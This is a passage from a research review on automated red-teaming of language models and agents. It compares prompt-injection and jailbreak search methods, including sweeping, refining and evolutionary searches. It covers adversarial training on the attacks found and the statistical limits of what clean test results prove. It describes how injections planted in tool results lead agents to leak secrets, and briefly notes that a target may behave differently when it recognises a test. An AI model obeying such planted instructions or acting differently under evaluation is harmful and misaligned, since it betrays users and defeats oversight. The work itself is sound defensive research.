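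The number of successes in the sample can reverse the ranking. PIMiner combines about five techniques in each injection, while AutoPI usually uses one or two, so a small sample of PIMiner's successes covers more techniques. In samples of eight from AgentDojo, PIMiner averaged 14.3 techniques and the sweep with rewrites averaged 10.1. The sweep averaged more only in samples of 60 or more. A successful injection that combines five techniques doesn't show that each would work alone, so PIMiner's coverage may overstate how many separate weaknesses it found.

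The labels came from three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5, which was given each injection's text but not which attacker had written it. The model's safety filter blocked some calls, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of CtH's, but hardly any of AutoPI's. The missing successes could have lowered the technique counts for PIMiner and CtH by one or two, but probably not by nine.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was a much harder target. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of one or two scenarios. AutoPI's sweep with rewrites broke six of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and the stock attack alone broke four. On the 57 scenarios AutoDojo could run, it broke four and AutoPI broke six. AutoPI's successes covered nine techniques, CtH's seven, PIMiner's four and AutoDojo's one. With so few successes and no equal-cost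 budget, these figures can't establish which strategy works best on robust targets.

### Independent and sequential attempts

AutoPI's refining and sweeping settings differ in their starting ideas as well as in how much they use feedback. A test by Wallace and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model without GPT-Red's training, and the target was a model from the GPT-5 series. The target had a high-priority instruction, like the support assistant's instruction to keep its discount code secret, and the attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target violate that instruction.

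In one version, the attacker made N independent attempts at each task. In the other, it made N attempts in sequence and could study the result of each before writing the next. Success rose with N in both versions. For the same number of queries to the target, sequential attempts succeeded on more tasks, and their lead grew with more queries.

This differs from the 2023 results of Chao and colleagues, in which each extra round helped PAIR less and PAIR got stuck in loops during very long conversations. Newer attackers are probably better at learning from a long record of failures. PAIR's test also used an easy target, on which there was little left to gain after the first two rounds.

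The budgets were equal only in queries to the target, and sequential attempts also need extra tokens and time. The sequential attacker had unusually rich feedback, including the target's token probabilities and comments from judge models, which testers of a hosted model may not get. Most importantly for a tester who wants a list of faults, the experiment measured only whether any attempt at a task succeeded, so the sequential attacker could have led by perfecting a single idea on every task.

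### Five hundred iterations of different things

*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, tests three jailbreak methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 iterations for each of 18 harmful requests from HarmBench. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to increase the target's attention to the suffix. GPTFuzzer alters templates from a human-written pool and tries each new template on every request. PAPILLON starts without templates and writes separate attacks for each request.

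| Method | Goals broken | Queries to the target | Attacker and judge fees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 9,000 | $0.47 | 3 h 9 min |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 6,600 | $2.70 | 5 h 47 min |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | Not reported | None | 6 h 26 min |

GPTFuzzer did best on success, fees and time. Its fees were about 3 cents per broken goal, compared with 68 cents for PAPILLON, mainly because it reused each new template across all 18 goals.

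The methods ran for the same number of iterations but had very different numbers of chances to succeed. GPTFuzzer tested 500 templates on every goal, while AttnGCG used its 500 steps to improve one suffix per goal, and only the reply to the finished suffix was judged. The comparison is therefore between an ASR@500 for GPTFuzzer and an ASR@1 for AttnGCG. The final judging also favored GPTFuzzer over PAPILLON. An outside judge checked GPTFuzzer's apparent successes one after another until it confirmed one, but it received only PAPILLON's best attempt for each goal. Martignago and colleagues did not check this judge against human readers.

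GPTFuzzer also started with 25 human-written templates that may already have worked on this target. The PAPILLON paper had reported the opposite ranking in its own tests. The 11-goal gap in this study is too large to attribute to chance, but the templates may explain more of it than the search does. The study also doesn't show how many different weaknesses GPTFuzzer's 15 successes exploited, and one good template could account for many of them.

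### More attempts on weaker and stronger targets

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tracked one evolutionary search as its budget grew. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 5, and the attacker learns from the scores of its earlier attempts. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that drew at least one reply rated 4 or higher, then the share that drew a 5.

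| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100%, 62% | 100%, 88% | 100%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96%, 36% | 100%, 68% | 100%, 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76%, 48% | 96%, 78% | 100%, 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40%, 28% | 74%, 46% | 90%, 72% |

Within ten attempts, attacks succeeded on every request against the weakest target at the lower threshold, while new successes against the strongest target were still appearing at 100 attempts. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report that the last 50 attempts against gpt-oss-120b raised the share of requests with a top-rated reply from 46% to 72%. This result seems to conflict with their conclusion that attempts beyond 50 add little.

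The rise doesn't show that evolution helped, because the experiment didn't include independent attempts, which might have produced a similar curve. If every request had the same chance of success on every attempt, a rate of 40% after 10 attempts would become 92% after 50. The search reached only 74%, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others, and the results give no clear sign that later attempts were better than early ones.

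### Width and depth on a screen

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that read a screenshot and decide where to click. The attacker adds harmless icons to the screenshot and succeeds if the agent clicks outside the correct element. In each round, the attacker proposes three sets of changes in parallel. The program keeps the most promising result, and the next round adds to it.

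With three proposals per round, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7.0% after one round to 22.2% after five. On the more vulnerable GUI-Owl-7B, it rose from 23.9% to 51.7%. Each extra round adds three attempts as well as more feedback, so these figures don't isolate the value of depth.

Random icons succeeded only about 3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that test stopped at 15 icons, while five rounds of the guided search can try up to 45. Yang and colleagues' tests with equal numbers of queries to the target are more informative. On the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the full method succeeded 33.0% of the time, compared with 18.0% and 18.3% for two rival searches that also used the target's responses. A version of the full method that placed its icons at random still reached 27.4%, beating both of these more elaborate searches. The choice of what to add therefore contributed more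 than the choice of where to put it. However, one of the rival searches could call its language model at most three times per screenshot, compared with 15 for the full method.

### Branching or starting again

The remaining comparison tests reliability rather than resistance to attack, but it also concerns how to allocate a budget. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated user. The usual method starts every conversation from the beginning. The paper's program, DIVERT, saves the state of a conversation, returns to a turn that seems likely to matter, and continues from there with a different user reply. It generates three replies and picks the one least like the original.

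Each method had 12 conversations per task. Restarting used 12 complete conversations, and branching used eight complete conversations and four branches. The target was an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The table gives averages over airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Method | Tasks with at least one failure | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting | 78 | 13.6 |
| Branching, ordinary user replies | 75 | 15.1 |
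| Branching, new replies written to challenge the agent | 80 | 15.8 |
| Branching, most different of three such replies | 81 | 16.2 |

Branching alone found failures with fewer tokens than restarting, but in fewer tasks, because each branch repeats the beginning of an earlier conversation. With deliberately varied replies, branching found failures in more tasks than restarting. On the airline tasks, two complete conversations and four branches exposed failures in 43 tasks using about 1.0 million tokens, only three more tasks than six complete conversations, which used 1.1 million.

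The simulated user, rather than the agent, may have caused some of the failures. Nakash and colleagues used a model to check the airline conversations, and it flagged about a quarter of the user's messages as not fitting the task. The rate was slightly lower for the branched messages than for the originals, so this problem probably doesn't explain the advantage of branching.

### Success and variety favor different searches

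The table brings together the comparisons that had a winner. For the customer-service agents, success means exposing at least one failure in a task.

| Comparison | Equal unit | More success | More variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring or exploiting | Probably the limit on tests | Exploiting | Exploring |
| Sweeping a catalogue or refining one attack | Attempts | Refining, with a good starting attack | Sweeping |
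| CtH or AutoPI's sweep with rewrites | Computation, for success only | CtH | AutoPI's sweep with rewrites |
| Independent or sequential attempts | Queries to the target | Sequential | Not measured |
| GPTFuzzer, PAPILLON or AttnGCG | Iterations, in name only | GPTFuzzer | Not measured |
| Guided icons or two rival searches | Queries to the target | Guided icons | Not measured |
| Branching or restarting | Conversations | Branching, slightly | Not measured |

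In the two studies that measured both success and variety, the deep search found fewer kinds of failure than the broad one, but it succeeded more often except when it started from a poor attack. Combining the searches raised both success and variety in each study, though AutoPI's combination used more computation and ASPIRE's probably ran more tests. The evidence is thin because both studies tested only prompt injection and confined their deep searches to a few starting ideas. They show that optimizing longer doesn't make up for a narrow start, but they leave open whether a deep search with more starting ideas would also be narrow.

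The attacker's starting knowledge often mattered as much as its search method. CtH's training, AgentDojo's stock attack and GPTFuzzer's templates all gave their searches a large advantage before any feedback arrived. When the strategies being compared start with different knowledge, it is easy to credit the wrong one.

None of these seven studies compares independent sampling, refinement, a quality-diversity archive and an attacker trained for variety on the same target with the same total budget. CtH, the trained attacker in the AutoPI study, was rewarded only for success, not for variety. The studies also don't count distinct failures on equal budgets using a set of classes that none of the searches had used.

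The AutoPI study comes closest, but its searches stopped at the first success in each scenario, so it can't show how many different ways one scenario can fail. The program can also continue after a success until its budget runs out. Damianakis and Psounis have released the program and the attacks it generated, so other researchers could run this longer test and sort the results with their own catalogue.

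## What the failures found are good for

AutoPI's sweep found more techniques than competing methods, while CtH broke more scenarios. Which result is more useful depends on how developers use the attacks. They use successful attacks to repair the target system, and they use test results, including failed attempts, as evidence that it is safe enough to release.

### Training a target on its own failures

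In adversarial training, developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for prompt injection. An automated attacker runs against the original model on practice tasks, each of which pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. The program stores each successful injection with its task.

The developers then train the model on the stored attacks. In supervised training, the program records what the model does on the same task without the injection, and trains it to take those actions with the injection present. In reinforcement learning, the model works on the attacked task itself and earns a reward of

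r = U · (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the model finishes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Both versions also include clean tasks, to keep the model useful when nobody is attacking it. Finally, the developers test the model on tasks and attacks it hasn't seen.

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant where a parcel is, and the delivery note contains a planted instruction to reveal the discount code. The assistant earns the reward only if it says where the parcel is and keeps the code secret, so it earns nothing by refusing to answer.

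Training can still make a model less capable. In one test by He and colleagues, supervised training cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40% to 15%. A low attack success rate after training may therefore be partly due to the agent completing fewer tasks of any kind, harmful or not.

Variety should matter because more examples of the same weakness eventually stop helping. Suppose repairing a weakness takes 50 examples. Training on a thousand attacks would repair only one weakness if they all exploited the same one, but ten if they were spread evenly over ten. Spreading them over a hundred would leave ten examples each, which might repair none. In practice, training on one weakness may also help with others, which would make variety less important.

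### More successful attacks, no better defense

He and colleagues compared training sets from three attackers. RL-Hammer and PISmith are existing attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and PIPETTE's attacker also earns a reward for new strategies. The last two columns of the table give the highest success rate against the trained model among three unseen attacks, two of them adaptive searches, on 40 scenarios.

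| Target and attacker | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
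| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more practice tasks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its attacks produced a weaker defense in three of four cases. The difference was eight of 40 scenarios in one of those cases and only one or two scenarios in the others (each scenario is 2.5 percentage points). A more successful attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a better defense, but these results don't show that it usually produces a worse one.

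To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked. They reduced the descriptions to a short dictionary of recurring strategies, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained a family of unseen attacks. The rating should rise as long as an attacker keeps discovering strategies that the unseen attacks also use. RL-Hammer's rating leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the early stages. Both attackers' training encourages varied text, but an attacker can vary its text by rewording one strategy.

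PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward only for successful attacks, and the reward is smaller the better the dictionary explains the attack. The program rebuilds the dictionary regularly, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward. The rating reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, and the attacks produced the strongest defense in all four cases.

However, PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most practice tasks and collected the most attacks. Variety, strength and quantity increased together, so the experiment can't show which improved the defense. He et al. acknowledge that they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause, or checked the model's ratings against human ones.

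### Training on two templates

In June, the same four researchers had reported that training on narrow attacks could leave a model more vulnerable to others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, they trained Qwen3 4B on a mixture of hand-written attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or about 21 more successful attacks in 420 cases.

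The 25.7% is the rate for the untrained model, so the comparison is between no training and the whole training mixture. It can't isolate the effect of adding the clustered attacks, though Damianakis and Psounis cite it as a case in which adding them raised the success rate. With training, average attack success across all five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but it rose for one of them.

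Another experiment in the June paper comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. The researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies, divided each run into five phases, and trained a fresh copy of the target on each phase's attacks. Without the reward, an unseen family of attacks succeeded 20% of the time against the first copy and 25% against the last. With the reward, its success rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trend favors variety, but the final difference is only five percentage points, and the first copy from the run with the reward was much weaker against these attacks.

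The number of training examples is easier to rule out as an explanation. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 jailbreak study by Dabas and colleagues, for the finding that robustness to unseen attacks improves when a training set of fixed size covers more skills, meaning reusable ways of building an attack. Holding the size fixed doesn't by itself rule out differences in attack strength, since the target may also resist the new skills poorly.

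A gap in training can also create a new weakness. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

### When varied attacks are too weak

A varied training set helps little if the target already resists everything in it. Many reinforcement-learning programs, including those behind RL-Hammer and PISmith, try a task several times and compare each try's reward with the group's average. If every try earns the same reward, the program has nothing to learn from.

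Suppose the program gives the support assistant eight tries at each attack, and it always finishes the customer's task. If an attack works 1% of the time, the assistant resists it on all eight tries in 92% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. If the attack works half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted. At first, the assistant also learns nothing from an attack that always works, because all eight tries fail. Supervised training avoids this last problem by showing the model what it should have done.

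In the June paper, six kinds of hand-written attack each succeeded between 6% and 17% of the time on the untrained Qwen3 4B. Training on these alone lowered the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks only from 33.3% to 26.0%, and that of an adaptive search from 57.5% to 50.0%. Training on attacks from the researchers' own automated attacker lowered the rates to 4.2% and 17.5%. Six kinds of attack were evidently not enough when each was weak. But the automated attacker was rewarded for new strategies, so its attacks were probably more varied as well as stronger.

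Training on a narrow set of attacks sometimes works surprisingly well. According to Damianakis and Psounis, SecAlign, a defense trained on two simple types of attack, was reported to be robust to stronger types it hadn't seen. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, also relies on hand-designed attacks. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B by He and colleagues, an average of 0.8% of unseen fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 0.4% against PIPETTE's full defense. The gap was wider under an adaptive evolutionary search, which succeeded on five of 40 scenarios against Meta-SecAlign and one against PIPETTE. The benefit of a richer training set may therefore appear only under adaptive attacks, although the two defenses also differ in how they were trained.

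### GPT-5.6 and its attacker

The largest test of adversarial training is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red, its self-play attacker. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set worked on a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each kind of task, along with all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

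GPT-Red also made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios modeled on a 2025 public competition, and less than 4% succeeded. All the human attacks from that competition failed on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of direct injections, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, whose robustness training included no attacks from GPT-Red.

These are large improvements, but GPT-Red was used both in training and in most of the tests, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. The human attacks are a more independent check, although the people who wrote them could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

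The results don't separate the effects of attack strength and variety. Success against the stronger half shows that developers can gain some protection from the strongest attacks without training on them, but the weaker half also came from a very capable attacker. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to train one copy of the model on strong attacks of a single kind and another on equally strong attacks of many kinds. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

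They did compare kinds of attacker while training a smaller model. An attacker that learned alongside the target produced a more robust target than fixed attackers did, even when a fixed attacker could refine its attacks on the target. This suggests why strength and variety are hard to separate. As in Yun and colleagues' experiments, a target that keeps learning forces its attacker to find new attacks. A fixed collection of attacks doesn't create this pressure, so a developer who trains on one has to seek variety deliberately.

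A cleaner experiment would compare two training sets, one covering a few attack strategies and the other many, with the same number of attacks and the same success rate on the untrained target. Adaptive attackers would then test the model trained on each set. AutoPI's labeled attacks could supply both sets, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a defense on them.

### What a clean test establishes

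After repairing a target, a developer needs to know how often it still fails. If each independent attempt causes a failure with probability p, the chance that n attempts all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. After n clean attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance.

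Three thousand attempts without a failure thus put the support assistant's failure rate below about 0.1%. If it answers 100,000 messages a month, that still allows up to about 100 leaks a month. This bound also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses one in ten, the bound rises to about 3.3/n.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this kind of calculation to work out which claims a test can support. The table gives the number of clean, independent attempts needed for claims at four failure rates. The second row gives the number of clean attempts that should make a tester shift the odds by a factor of 100 from the stated rate toward half that rate.

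| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean test at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 100-fold toward half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support both claims at a failure rate of 1% but neither at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks can establish useful claims about common failures but are far too small to do so for rare, catastrophic ones.

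Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most that a test could feasibly include. Automated red teaming can exceed that, and Perez and colleagues had already sent half a million questions in 2022. The harder condition to meet is independence. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, and for groups of m prompts with correlation ρ, the effective number of attempts is roughly

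n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

A set of 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provides about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.6% to about 2%. A sampler that keeps rewording a few ideas therefore gives weaker assurance than the same number of independent prompts would.

Kaur also argues that for common failures, a clean test is stronger evidence than one observed failure. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts to decide whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. This is less striking than it sounds, because the tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and three at the lower, so even seeing exactly one favors the lower rate, by a factor of about seven.

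### Inputs from a different source

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Kaur proves this with a model that fails on one kind of input, which hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the model's real use. A test of any size can come back clean even though the model fails almost every time in practice. A clean result is therefore evidence about real use only if the tester has some reason to think the two sets of inputs are alike.

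Kaur found that prompts within two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That is a problem for estimating failures in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the sample represented ordinary users.

If the support assistant's tester draws messages from last month's customers, the bound applies to customers like them, but not to someone who deliberately tries to extract the code. Running more of the same fixed attacks would only have made the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke look more secure.

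### What a failed search establishes

The 3/n bound, like Good–Turing estimates, doesn't apply to the individual attempts of an adaptive search, so Kaur counts the whole search as one trial. By the exact formula, one failed search rules out only success rates above 95% for searches of that kind. Twenty independent failed searches lower the limit to about 14%.

That limit is loose, but it concerns something a sample of ordinary messages can't measure: the chance that a determined attacker with the same methods and budget would succeed. How much a failed search should reassure a tester depends on how good the search is at telling a weak target from a strong one. Let q₁ be the chance that it succeeds on an unacceptably weak target and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. After n independent failed searches, the odds that the target is acceptable increase by a factor of

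[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]^n.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed search multiplies the odds by nine. In Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if q₀ is 0.85, one failed search multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though the search breaks weak targets just as often. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the attackers in this literature.

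Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. For example, they could plant a hidden flaw in 20 copies of the support assistant and count how often the search finds it. If the search finds the flaw in only two copies, its failure to find one in the real assistant is weak evidence that the assistant is sound. Kaur notes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and a target that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. In either case, the control makes the search look more informative than it is.

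A successful search is much easier to interpret. One reproducible leak proves that the assistant can leak, whatever procedure found it, but it doesn't show how often customers will trigger that leak.

### Choosing a search for each use

When failures are used to repair the model, the evidence favors a varied search, provided its attacks still work on the current target. A quality-diversity archive or an attacker rewarded for new strategies suits this better than repeatedly optimizing one attack. When the target resists nearly every attack, developers need optimization to get any useful training examples, and they should run it from many different starting points.

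Of these strategies, only independent sampling from realistic inputs directly supports the 3/n bound on the failure rate in ordinary use. Archives and trained attackers deliberately change the mix of inputs, which helps testers discover failures but means the resulting failure rates don't reflect ordinary use. For assurance against determined attackers, testers need several independent deep searches and a positive control. They can also use Good–Turing estimates to gauge how likely another search is to find something new.

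A team can't use the same attempts both to repair the target and to gain assurance about it. Training changes the target, so earlier clean results no longer apply, and resistance to the attacks used in training is little evidence of resistance to unseen ones. It makes sense to use the early budget for varied attacks, then train the target, and reserve enough for new deep searches and a fresh random sample afterwards.
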